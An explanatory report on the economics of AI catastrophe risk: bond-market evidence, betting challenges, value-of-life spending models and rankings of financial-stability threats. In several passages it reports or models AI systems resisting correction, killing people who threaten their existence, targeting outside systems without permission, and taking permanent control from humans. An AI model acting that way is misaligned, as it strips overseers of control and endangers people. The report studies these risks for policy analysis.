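Taken at face value, the Ramsey rule allows two explanations. Each release might have lowered the annual growth rate investors expect by about 0.05 percentage points, or it might have lowered the yearly probability they assign to an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. An extreme outcome here means either extinction or a society so rich that money no longer matters.

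Andrews and Farboodi regard these figures as surprisingly large. They imply that investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 2.9 percentage points over 30 releases. Since the chance can't fall below zero, investors would have had to start with an estimate of at least 2.9% a year, or about 26% over a decade. It is hard to believe they saw that much risk while making thirty-year loans at a real rate of 1.6%.

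They also checked whether a changing fear of extinction could fully explain the price changes. An ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond that pay out on the same day would both be worthless after extinction. If only the chance of extinction had changed, the two prices would have moved by the same percentage. At longer maturities ordinary bonds gained more, so something else must have changed too, perhaps expected inflation.

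Other explanations depend on who would gain from AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) gives the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University. In his model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the gains go to people who own risky assets such as shares. People who hold safe bonds may expect to become poorer, so they save more. Sumner finds the assumptions about income in such models implausible. Ricardo Caballero of MIT suggests a more optimistic version in which AI makes wealthy people richer and they save most of the gain.

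Bonds could also have become safer if investors thought that AI would boost growth and improve the government's finances. That should have made it cheaper to insure against an American default, but Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of such insurance.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) produced the opposite result from Maresca's 2026 model. In the earlier paper, Maresca assumes that AI will take over people's work and that each household will control a share of the AI in proportion to its wealth on the day the technology arrives. Households therefore compete to be rich by then. In his main scenarios, this competition raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. The rise happens before the technology exists and doesn't require anyone to fear extinction. Expected automation alone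 could therefore raise or lower interest rates, depending mostly on how people think the gains will be divided.

None of these explanations shows why yields didn't rise after disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that those releases weren't really bad news. Even around them, forecasters on average became slightly more confident that human-level AI would arrive before 2040.

The study's conclusion has changed more between versions than the direction of the yield movements it reports. When the first version appeared, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title question with "No". In the July 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because AI releases seem to move the prices of bonds with no direct connection to AI. The evidence that investors are paying attention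 to this possibility is stronger than the evidence that they hold any particular belief about it.

### Cowen's challenge

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, asks why people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe aren't betting on it. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he suggests that they spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options and keep the rest of their savings invested as usual. A put option gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price. If that price is far below today's, the option is cheap and pays only after a crash. Cowen suspects that people who won't buy these options don't really believe things will turn out so badly.

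One objection is that no investment pays after extinction. Cowen answers that most bad scenarios would include a period of visible trouble, when the options would pay and their owners would still be alive. He is right about recoverable disruptions and probably about a gradual catastrophe, but not about a sudden seizure of control.

*A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) responds to people who expect an AI catastrophe to come as a complete surprise. It argues that if markets won't fall beforehand, these people are predicting that their own arguments will never persuade the investors who set prices.

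Persuading a few investors of the risk might not be enough to move bond prices. When a hedge fund discovers that a company is a fraud, it can bet against the shares and profit when the truth comes out, so one well-informed fund can correct the price. A fund that correctly foresaw sudden extinction would profit only if other investors came to agree with it before it happened. Bond prices may therefore reflect what most savers think about extinction, even if a few people know better.

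Borrowing avoids the problem because the borrower gets the money now. The economist Bryan Caplan describes such a bet in Bet On It's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026). He paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. In effect, Colburn is borrowing at nearly 20% a year above inflation. Someone normally willing to repay $304 in four years for $250 today should accept these terms only if he puts the chance of the world ending by then above 39%. Even then, a cheaper bank loan would be better, since he wouldn't have to repay that either if the world ended.

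Another reply is that bets on disaster are expensive to hold while nothing happens. Suppose that $10,000 of one-year put options would pay $200,000 in a crash, so that they break even if the chance of a crash is 5% a year. An investor who puts the yearly chance of an ordinary crash at 3% and of an AI disaster at 1% would expect to lose $2,000 a year on the options. She might still buy them as insurance, but declining them wouldn't prove that she was insincere about the 1%. If she claimed that an AI disaster had a 10% chance of crashing the market this year, she would expect the options to return $26,000 on average for every $10,000 she spent, and Cowen's question would be much harder to avoid.

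Many people worried about AI also expect AI companies to do very well before anything goes wrong. The newsletter Slow Boring reports that their investment advice has mostly been optimistic, such as buying shares in Nvidia. Cowen doesn't count such purchases, because shares usually earn a normal return even when the buyer's reasons are wrong. That is a fair way to judge what people believe about catastrophe, but buying Nvidia was still better investment advice than buying options that expired worthless while share prices rose.

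Strange Loop Canon's *betting on ai risk* lists, among the common replies, that investors haven't considered the question or can't foresee an event of this kind. Cowen says that if markets do price such risks badly, people have even more reason to buy the options. Chow and colleagues doubt that professionals would overlook such a large opportunity. They estimated in 2023 that a three-percentage-point rise in long-term rates would be worth about $1 trillion to people betting against American government bonds. They also note that shares in lithium producers rose by 461% after the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, although the use of lithium was secret.

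The lithium example is less reassuring than it looks, because some people knew what was in the bomb and investors could profit from a good guess within months. Nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone in 2040, and a fund manager who bet on it would probably lose her clients long before then. Cowen's challenge is therefore better for testing whether people mean what they say than for measuring the risk, which would be the same if no worried person placed a bet.

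### The high yields of late 2026

Investors who bet against long-term American government bonds in January 2023, as Chow and colleagues suggested, had probably made money by late September 2026, when the ten-year yield was at its highest since 2007. The rise in yields does not by itself show that investors had begun to expect or fear transformative AI.

Energy prices are a simpler explanation for the jump that month. Higher oil prices raised expected inflation and made investors expect higher interest rates from the Federal Reserve. The US government was also borrowing roughly 6% of national output a year, and lenders may want a higher return to buy so many new bonds. Faster growth might not solve that problem. Halperin points out in the interview that it would bring in more tax, but by his own theory it would also raise the government's borrowing costs.

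AI can raise interest rates even if no one expects extinction or a growth explosion. Companies that borrow to build data centres compete with governments and homeowners for the same savings. Christensen and Rudebusch cite a speech by Barr of the Federal Reserve, who expected AI to increase the demand for capital and said households might save less if they expected higher wages. The size of the effect is uncertain. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a model of the AI boom in which rates rise only moderately, because people who are unsure whether the boom will continue save more. According to the economics newsletter The Overshoot, the effect of faster productivity growth on interest rates is far from obvious.

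In principle, these causes should leave different traces.

| Possible cause of higher yields | What else should happen |
|---|---|
| Dearer oil | Ordinary bond yields rise more than inflation-linked ones, especially over the next few years |
| Public debt | Yields rise most in countries that borrow heavily |
| AI investment | Real yields rise along with companies' spending and borrowing |
| Expected rapid growth | Long-term real yields rise in many countries, and growth forecasts rise too |
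| Fear of extinction | Long-term real yields rise in many countries, but growth forecasts don't |

In practice, the causes of a rise in yields are hard to separate. Higher oil prices, the AI executives' warnings and OpenAI's pause in training all came within a few weeks in September. An AI company that borrows $50 billion for data centres also raises both investment and growth forecasts, so even an analyst with good data might attribute the same rise in yields to either.

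### How an assessor should use prices

Bond yields can help rule out only extreme claims about what investors believe. If most investors thought AI had an even chance of transforming the world within five years, long-term real rates would almost certainly be several percentage points higher. But a 1% chance of extinction over ten years would add only 0.1 percentage points, about the size of the average move around a single AI release. Even if every investor accepted the panel experts' hazard of 0.14% a year for rapid AI progress, and took the catastrophe to mean extinction, nobody could detect the effect in government bond yields.

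How much calm prices should reassure anyone depends on whether investors would notice the danger. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, meaning a hazard of at least 1% a year. If the risk is low, there is a 95% chance that bond yields look normal. If it is high and investors are poor at judging it, yields might still look normal 80% of the time. Seeing normal yields should then lower her estimate only slightly:

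(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 8.6%

If she trusts investors more and thinks they would miss a high risk only 30% of the time, her estimate should fall to about 3.4%. These inputs are invented, but they show where the disagreement between Cowen and his critics matters. She shouldn't use a hazard calculated from bond yields to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost, because small errors about inflation or public debt would affect the calculation more than the hazard does.

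Changes in real yields for distant years are more informative than today's headline rate. If ten-year inflation-linked bonds yield 2% and twenty-year ones yield 2.6%, the implied real yield for the second decade is about 3.2% a year. The effects of a current oil shock should have faded by then. If that second-decade yield rose by two or three percentage points across several countries, without a matching rise in public borrowing, it would be a good reason to find out what investors had learned. The rise alone wouldn't show whether they expected great wealth or disaster.

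Share prices are a poorer guide. Transformative AI could raise profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them, and the company that builds it may not be listed. High prices for AI shares might even reflect fear. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models people buying these shares to protect themselves in case AI takes away their income. AI agents wrote most of the paper, which describes a possible mechanism but does not measure its effect.

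To gauge the risk of recoverable disruptions, an assessor can look at the prices of contracts that people could still collect on afterwards. Since 2023 insurers have sold catastrophe bonds whose buyers lose money after a very large cyber event. If buyers began to demand much higher returns on these bonds but not on hurricane bonds, they would probably be worried about computer failures, though not necessarily about AI. The prices of put options on bank shares could offer a similar hint. These prices cover only the next few years, but that is also the period in which a bank supervisor could act.

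## Putting a value on reducing the risk

The prices of catastrophe bonds and bank options show what investors will pay to protect their money, but they leave out deaths, which would account for most of the harm in the worst outcomes. Governments put a value on preventing deaths when they decide whether a safer road junction is worth building, and several economists have applied the same method to AI. The evidence consists of models and one comparison with real spending, on defence against asteroids.

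### What a statistical life is

The value of a statistical life is an amount per life saved, inferred from what people or governments pay for small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people each pay $1,000 for a device that lowers their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they pay $10 million, and on average the devices save one of them. The value of a statistical life is therefore at least $10 million. It isn't the price of any particular person's life, or an amount that someone in the group would accept in exchange for certain death.

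Economists often use the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs to estimate the value of preventing one death. American government agencies value each death prevented at about $10 million or more when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

### From the pandemic to $100,000 a person

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) compares the risk from AI with that of the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans responded to a mortality risk of about 0.3% by cutting back their economic activity, giving up about 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

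Jones accepts that the comparison is loose. The pandemic was short, and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. In an earlier paper, he and two colleagues calculated that society would have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

The value of a statistical life gives a more direct answer. For a 1% risk of death, the sum is:

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000

A payment of $100,000 is more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000 in the United States. But it would protect all the years a person has left, perhaps forty or more. Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 6% of GDP per person.

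The $100,000 is the most a person should pay to remove the whole risk. How much society should spend also depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk.

### How spending lowers the risk in Jones's model

Jones's full model has one dangerous period, which lasts ten years in the main case and ends with a 1% chance that everyone dies. No amount of money can remove half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the rest, a second year's GDP removes half of what remains, and so on. If Y is total spending measured in years of GDP, then:

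remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^Y

In the model, the optimal level of spending is the point beyond which giving up more consumption would harm people more than the added safety would benefit them. In the main case, this is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in total, and it lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.67%.

Jones also changed one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending per year, % of GDP |
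|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 |

Since nobody knows the right values, he ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, mostly because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. When the initial risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

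### Counting ten years of costs

The main result, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years, doesn't agree with the simple calculation that introduces it. That spending would cost each American about $134,000. It would lower their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million.

The March 2025 version of the model appears to include the safety benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. With the full cost included, the best level of spending in the main case is zero. Even the first dollars reduce risk at a rate of only about 0.35 percentage points for spending equal to a year of GDP, so $85,000 buys about $35,000 worth of safety. Spending would be worthwhile only if either its effectiveness or the risk were about two and a half times as high. Jones repeats in the published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP a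 year is justified in most cases, so the number of years counted is worth checking before relying on that figure.

There is still a case for spending money on AI safety. Jones chose figures for the effectiveness of that spending that seemed plausible, but no one has measured them. The first few billion dollars spent on neglected research, a tiny share of America's annual GDP of about $29 trillion, might achieve far more per dollar than the model assumes.

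It is more useful to ask what a given reduction in risk is worth. If a life is valued at $10 million, lowering the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.99% is worth $1,000 to each American, or $340 billion for the whole country. An official can compare that sum with the cost of a particular programme without deciding what share of GDP the country should spend.

### Whether people not yet born should count

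Jones's main case gives no weight to future generations. To include them, he adds one generation the size of today's population and values each member's life at twice the remaining life of an average American, who is about 40. This triples the value at stake, which would be just enough to justify some spending in his main case if the full ten years of costs were included.

In a May 2026 lecture, published by the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh discussed two views of the harm extinction would do. One is that it harms only the people alive at the time, because people who never exist can't lose anything. The other is that it also destroys the value of all the lives that would have followed, which could number in the trillions. Leigh finds it hard to believe that those lives have no value. He also objects to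 discounting future lives the way economists discount money. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one person who lived five hundred years ago would count for more than everyone alive today.

If trillions of possible future people count as much as people alive today, almost any sacrifice by the present generation to reduce the risk is worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments can't base policy on an argument that demands so much, and don't need to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. This is convincing for cheap measures, but whether expensive measures with uncertain results are worthwhile may depend on how much weight future people are given.

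### The value of a life in asteroid defence

In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) looked at what governments actually spend, rather than what they should spend, to prevent asteroid impacts, which could also kill everyone. The United States began funding asteroid defence seriously in 2015, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path.

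Chevalier puts the yearly chance of an asteroid strike that destroys the United States, or a substantial part of it, at about 2.4 in a million. She guesses that the American programme has halved this. Over ten years, that lowers the risk by 12 in a million. She puts the cost, generously, at $3 billion. With 340 million Americans protected, the cost per life saved is:

$3 billion / (0.000012 × 340 million) ≈ $735,000

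She rounds this to $750,000. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth only $7,500 a person. *The Right Price for Defending Against Existential Risk of Asteroids* (Walsh, 2017) reports that the judge and economist Richard Posner used a figure in between, $2 million a life, when he considered extinction.

| Value of a life | Worth of avoiding a 1% risk, per person | Per year over 20 years, % of GDP | Worth of cutting the risk from 1% to 0.99%, all Americans |
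|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100,000 | 5.9 | $340 billion |
| $2 million | $20,000 | 1.2 | $68 billion |
| $750,000 | $7,500 | 0.4 | $26 billion |

A programme that achieved the reduction in the last column would be worthwhile at a cost of $10 billion for any of these values, but at $100 billion only for the highest.

The $750,000 figure depends heavily on its assumptions. About two-fifths of the risk in Chevalier's calculation comes from smaller asteroids that could destroy a city, but she counts such a strike as killing every American. Leaving those asteroids out raises the figure to about $1.2 million. However, she thinks the programme has lowered the risk permanently, and counting fifty years of protection instead of ten would reduce the figure to about $150,000, before the cost of continued monitoring.

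The price a buyer pays is also not the most she would have paid. Someone who buys a smoke alarm for $20 may value her life at more than $20 divided by the risk the alarm removes. Chevalier accepts that the true value could be higher, for instance if each further dollar buys less protection than the last.

### Which value fits a risk that everyone shares

The $10 million figure comes from risks that people face separately. A driver who buys a safer car protects herself and her family, and she expects the rest of the world to carry on even if she dies. To apply the figure to extinction, Jones has to assume that losing everyone is as bad as the sum of the individual losses.

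This may overstate what people would pay. Chevalier points out that much of the benefit of preventing extinction goes to people in other countries, and voters may care less about them than about themselves. Low spending on asteroid defence might also mean that people consider extinction less bad than the sum of the deaths. But in a 2023 survey that she cites, 60% of American adults gave asteroid defence top priority among NASA's tasks and only 9% opposed it. The low spending may therefore have more to do with how hard it is to judge tiny probabilities.

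For other reasons, the ordinary figure may be too low. When one person dies, her children and friends live on, and her work and savings still benefit somebody. Extinction would destroy all of that. People may also accept dangers for themselves that they wouldn't accept for everybody, because a family or a nation can survive the death of one member.

Whichever of these arguments is right, the method becomes less reliable for large risks. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 10% risk of death would be worth $1 million a person, or almost twelve years of GDP per person. Few people could raise that much, and the more people paid, the more they would have to give up things they needed. The amount they would pay therefore can't keep rising in proportion to the risk.

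For small reductions in risk, an American official has good reason to start with $10 million a life, because her government would otherwise value preventing the same citizen's death at $10 million on the road and $750,000 in a disaster. Chevalier's $750,000 figure describes what governments do, and governments can be wrong. It is still a useful test, because a programme whose benefits exceed its costs at $750,000 a life is justified at either figure.

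### A planner who can refuse the technology

Jones assumes that advanced AI will arrive and asks how much to spend on making it safer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers whether humanity should build it at all. In its model, a benevolent planner makes the choice for everyone. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year without AI that takes over decisions from people, and might grow by 30% a year with it, but the AI could also cause a catastrophe.

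They consider several ways this could happen. The AI might have the wrong goals from the start, in which case everyone dies at once. It might begin with good goals but resist correction when circumstances change, and cause extinction decades later. The danger might also grow with the economy, for example through pollution or people's loss of purpose. They also count permanent disempowerment as doom.

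In the main case, which discounts the future at 3% a year, the planner accepts at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner builds the AI only if people have at least 196 years left. If the danger keeps rising with consumption, the planner never builds it.

These answers depend mostly on how quickly extra money loses its value to people, which Growiec and Prettner call θ (it is γ in the Ramsey rule).

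| θ | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (main case) | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

If θ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can exceed. When θ is 1.5, the formula is:

wellbeing = 2 × (1 − 1/√C)

C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to stay alive. The published results are consistent with a starting value of about 47,000. At that level, people already have 99.5% of the wellbeing that unlimited wealth could give them, so even explosive growth would add almost nothing to their wellbeing to compensate for a risk of death.

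A starting value of 47,000 is hard to defend because, for somebody who consumes $47,000 a year, it implies that a person could survive on $1 a year. If the minimum needed to survive were $1,000 a year, C would be 47 and people would have about 85% of the possible wellbeing. The highest acceptable risk would then rise from 0.28% to about 9%.

This also explains much of the difference from Jones. Growiec and Prettner's main case implies that humanity's future is worth about 14,000 times a year's consumption, while Jones values an average American's remaining life at 180 times. Part of the gap arises because Growiec and Prettner count an endless future and Jones counts one lifetime, but with a minimum of $1,000, their figure would fall to about 400.

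Pethokoukis (2025), in *The economics of AI apocalypse*, complains that conclusions like these depend entirely on assumptions nobody can prove. He is right about the exact threshold, but the table still supports the weaker conclusion that people who gain little from extra wealth should be very reluctant to risk their lives for it.

The argument is weaker if AI makes people healthier as well as richer. In a 2024 paper, Jones found that relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI reduced mortality. Extra years of life can remain valuable to people who already have all the money they want.

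Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay if nobody could stop AI development. With θ at 1, removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. Consumption that grows by 30% a year increases eightfold in seven or eight years, so people who paid this would reach each later level of consumption only seven or eight years later than otherwise. But the first few years would be terrible, since people would have to live on an eighth of what they consume now.

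### Why markets and governments spend too little

Even on cautious assumptions, many of these calculations justify spending more on safety than a developer would choose to. Leigh's explanation is that a company can sell a more capable model, but if it finds a way to make all models safer, its rivals and the public get most of the benefit, so it has less reason to look for one.

Governments also have an incentive to leave the spending to each other. Suppose a $10 billion programme would lower the chance of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points. On average, it would save about 82,000 lives worldwide, at roughly $120,000 each. If Australia paid for it alone, only about 270 of those lives would be Australian, at a cost of $37 million each. A treasury that counted only its own citizens would reject the programme and hope that another country paid.

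This explains less about the United States, whose population is so large that the same programme would cost it only about $3 million per American life saved. Other parts of Leigh's account fit the United States better. Officials can easily underestimate the risk of human extinction because it has never happened. Voters gain little from studying a danger they can't affect and, as with a halt, they can't see the disaster that a government has prevented. People not yet born may have the most to lose, and they can't vote.

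Spending on asteroid defence supports both explanations. The United States and Europe pay for nearly all of it, and most other countries pay almost nothing. But Chevalier notes that American leaders kept funding asteroid defence in their 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk. Free-riding can't explain that difference, because other countries would benefit from both.

Some shared dangers do get funded. *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari's slides on Jones's paper, puts American spending on climate change at about 0.6% to 1.2%, presumably of GDP. But the causes of climate change are better understood than those of an AI catastrophe, and the money buys visible things such as wind farms and sea walls.

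### Whether money can buy safety

All of these calculations assume that someone knows how to reduce the risk by spending money. The economist Joshua Gans doubts this. He argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI development dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable.

Growiec (2024), in *Existential risk from transformative AI*, thinks that adding computing power alone can't solve the problem of giving AI the right goals. Lashkari says that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how fast AI develops, so it is hard to separate spending on safety from slowing AI down. Money can pay for researchers, independent tests and better security, but nobody has shown how much any of these lowers the chance of extinction.

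If slowing down is the only method that works, however, it can still be worth paying for, and the price is the growth that people give up. Suppose AI would add one percentage point to annual growth. A one-year delay would then leave output about 1% lower than it would have been in each of the next forty years. Ignoring discounting and other growth, that costs each American:

40 × 0.01 × $85,000 = $34,000

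If a life is valued at $10 million, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.34 percentage points. At $750,000 a life, it would have to lower the risk by about 4.5 points. Like a shorter halt, a delay achieves nothing without safety work. It also achieves nothing if it simply lets a rival country catch up.

Gans's prediction that nobody will slow down was too strong, since OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. But it paused in response to particular incidents, and a delay of a year or more would be a much better test of his claim.

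He also doubts the danger itself. He thinks a superintelligent AI would kill people only if they threatened its existence, and that people have no reason to threaten something so valuable to them. But an AI could also harm people to take the land and energy they use. And people might try to switch off a valuable system because it had begun to behave dangerously, as OpenAI did with its agents.

### When people survive without power

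The value of a statistical life measures the loss of life, so it can't directly price an outcome in which everyone survives but humans permanently lose control. Lashkari raises this problem when he asks about catastrophes that don't end in death, such as an extreme concentration of power or the loss of the fulfilment people get from work.

Growiec and Prettner assign a value of zero to both disempowerment and extinction. Treating them as equal may be right if disempowerment leaves people in misery, but most people would surely rather live comfortably without influence than die.

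Health economists face a similar problem with illnesses that make life worse without ending it. They ask patients how many years in good health they would consider as good as a longer period with the illness. The same question could work for disempowerment. If someone thinks that forty years of comfortable life without power is as good as thirty years of life as it is now, she considers disempowerment a quarter as bad as losing all forty years. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of it would be worth:

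0.01 × 0.25 × $10 million = $25,000

The difference between extinction and comfortable disempowerment matters when an official uses survey answers that combine them. If a 1% risk is split evenly between the two, avoiding it is worth $62,500 a person, instead of the $100,000 it would be worth if the whole risk were extinction.

The method has serious weaknesses. People asked today have either always had some political influence or lived without it while hoping for change. Some might welcome a richer life under AI and demand no compensation, while others might consider life under AI worse than death. People who grew up without power might say they were content, either because they were or because they had never known anything else.

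Someone who gives no weight to people who never exist can ignore everyone that extinction would prevent from being born. She would still have to consider people born into a world that humans no longer controlled, because they would exist. If their lives were bad enough, she could reasonably pay more to prevent lasting disempowerment than to prevent extinction.

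## Ranking the risk against other threats to stability

To decide what to address first, an official needs to rank the risk of disempowerment or extinction against threats such as pandemics and public debt. Knowing what it is worth to reduce that one risk isn't enough. The evidence for a ranking consists of surveys, central banks' own judgements, a few forecasts and two pieces of economic theory.

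### What the 87% were worried about

In September and October 2026, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked people at broker-dealers, banks, investment funds and advisory firms which risks to financial stability they considered salient. The Federal Reserve published the answers on 13 November. International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026) compares them with the spring survey:

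| Risk | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 50% | 87% |
| Fall in the price of risky assets | 35% | 52% |
| Higher long-term interest rates | 20% | 48% |
| Cyberattacks | 20% | 43% |
| Sustainability of government debt | 30% | 43% |

Only 23 people answered the autumn survey, according to Mint, so 20 named AI and 10 named cyberattacks. One person's answer changes a percentage by more than four points. The categories also overlap, because someone who expects AI shares to crash could name AI, a fall in risky assets or both.

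Most of the worry about AI concerned financial risks and cyberattacks. The Saudi newspaper *Al-Eqtisadiah* quotes the Federal Reserve's summary, which groups the answers under three headings: high share prices, which could fall if profits disappoint; complex financing; and cybersecurity, which covers attacks by hostile states and damage that advanced AI models might do themselves. Damage by AI models is the closest the summary comes to loss of control. The 87% covers all three headings, so it doesn't show how many of the 20 people were thinking of loss of control.

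A risk that many people mention isn't necessarily the most harmful. Habertürk reports that cyberattacks and government debt, which tied for last place in the table, could have the gravest consequences. The survey also doesn't measure probability. According to the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, officials want to know which events would be of greatest concern "should they occur".

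The top-ranked risk also changes quickly. investingLive's *The Fed's twice yearly Financial Stability Report highlights* reported that persistent inflation ranked first in spring 2024 but fell to fifth that autumn, when government debt replaced it. Policy uncertainty ranked first in the Federal Reserve's November 2025 report. By spring 2026, Newsquawk's *Fed survey respondents put geopolitical risks in top spot* (2026) reported geopolitical tension first, an oil shock second and AI third. The survey is a good record of what people in markets are talking about, and a supervisor can use it to spot worries she has missed. But it is a poor basis for a ten-year plan, because a risk can fall in the ranking without becoming less serious, as America's debt did between 2024 and 2026.

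### Where central banks put loss of control

The main risks in the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) are AI share prices, weak public finances and tensions over trade and energy. Its foreword also mentions cyber threats and dependence on a few technology suppliers. The ECB doesn't think euro area banks would lose much directly if AI shares fell, but they could be hurt through their links to investment funds and other lenders.

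The Bank of England lists government debt, risky lending (including private credit) and the prices of risky assets as threats to financial stability. It treats the difficulty of controlling AI agents as worsening cyber and operational risks, and doesn't list it separately.

Andrew Bailey's August letter to G20 finance ministers calls cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. Alexander Martin (2026) notes in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that the letter followed tests in which models from several developers targeted outside systems without permission. Those incidents were losses of control, but the letter described the risk to ministers as a cyber problem.

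This makes sense for a bank, whose repairs are much the same either way. It works less well for governments, which can't arrest or bargain with a runaway agent. The label also covers only incidents that end, so these lists leave out lasting disempowerment.

Wider surveys rank the risks differently. For its *Global Risk Report*, the United Nations asked 1,300 people in 155 countries about 28 risks. They considered inaction on climate change the most important, and 36% expected a large-scale war within a year. Concern about AI rose sharply. Six years after Covid-19, concern about pandemics fell more than concern about any other risk, though the chance of a pandemic probably hasn't fallen as fast.

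For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 experts to judge risks over different periods. Harmful outcomes of AI ranked about 30th for the next two years but fifth for the next ten. A central banker and a defence planner who agree about AI could therefore rank it very differently if they plan over different periods.

### Six things to compare

**Probability** is the obvious place to start, but threats have to be compared over the same period and with the same definition of harm.

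**Size** is the loss if the event happens. It is usually measured as lost output, which leaves out deaths. Leigh's lecture, published by the Australian Treasury, cites the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, who found that the loss from a disaster can far exceed the lost consumption, especially when the lives lost are also valued.

**Recovery** matters so much that Leigh builds it into his definition of welfare:

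W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(cₜ) Sₜ dt

This is the expected total of wellbeing, u, from consumption, c, over all future years, with later years discounted at the rate ρ. S is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. In a depression or a war, c falls and later recovers, but S never returns to 1 after an extinction.

A rough calculation shows how large the difference is. Suppose a financial crisis lowers world output by 10% for five years. That costs half a year's output. If output would otherwise have grown by 1.5% a year, and people discount the future at 3%, everything that an extinction would destroy is worth:

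1 / (0.03 − 0.015) ≈ 67 years of output

On these assumptions, extinction is about 130 times as bad as the crisis, so a 3% annual chance of the crisis and a 0.02% annual chance of extinction would deserve roughly equal weight.

Considering whether action would lower each risk can reverse a ranking based on danger alone. The next billion dollars may be better spent on a smaller threat with a known remedy than on a larger one that nobody knows how to reduce.

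A threat belongs on the list of whichever institution can act on it. For example, a central bank can lend to a bank at short notice, but it can't negotiate an arms treaty.

Threats to stability overlap, and one can cause or worsen another. The Bank of England warns that AI financing ties markets more closely together, and that rising public debt leaves governments less able to respond to the next shock. Suppose two crises each have a 5% chance of happening this year. If they are unrelated, the chance of both is 0.25%. If the first would raise the chance of the second to 40%, the chance of both is 2%, eight times as high.

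### A ranking in figures

Every number in the next table is illustrative, including the totals. Losses are in years of world output, so 0.05 means a twentieth of a year's output, or about $5 trillion.

| Threat | Chance per year (illustrative) | Loss in years of output (illustrative) | Expected annual loss, % of output (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign debt crisis in a large economy | 3% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
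| Collapse of AI share prices | 8% | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Pandemic like Covid-19 | 2% | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Nuclear war | 0.2% | 3 | 0.60 |
| AI: contained incident | Near 100% | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| AI: recoverable disruption | 0.5% | 0.035 | 0.02 |
| AI: lasting disempowerment | 0.05% | 17 | 0.85 |
| AI: extinction | 0.03% | 67 | 2.0 |

Some of the inputs are based on research. A 2021 epidemiological study by Marco Marani and colleagues implies roughly a 2% chance a year of a pandemic as severe as Covid-19. The loss from a recoverable disruption matches the average in the Lloyd's payments study. The 0.03% figure is the chance of an AI catastrophe implied by the Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecasts if progress is slow. The rest are guesses, including the assumption behind the disempowerment figure that people consider disempowerment a quarter as bad as extinction.

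The table ranks extinction first by a wide margin, but that ranking depends on extinction's annual probability, the figure with the least evidence. If that probability is 0.0015%, as the sceptics in the 2023 forecasting experiment implied, extinction's expected loss drops from 2.0% to 0.1% of output, below all four threats that don't come from AI. Recoverable disruption stays near the bottom on almost any plausible figures. Even at a 5% chance a year, its expected loss would be about 0.18% of output, slightly above that of a debt crisis.

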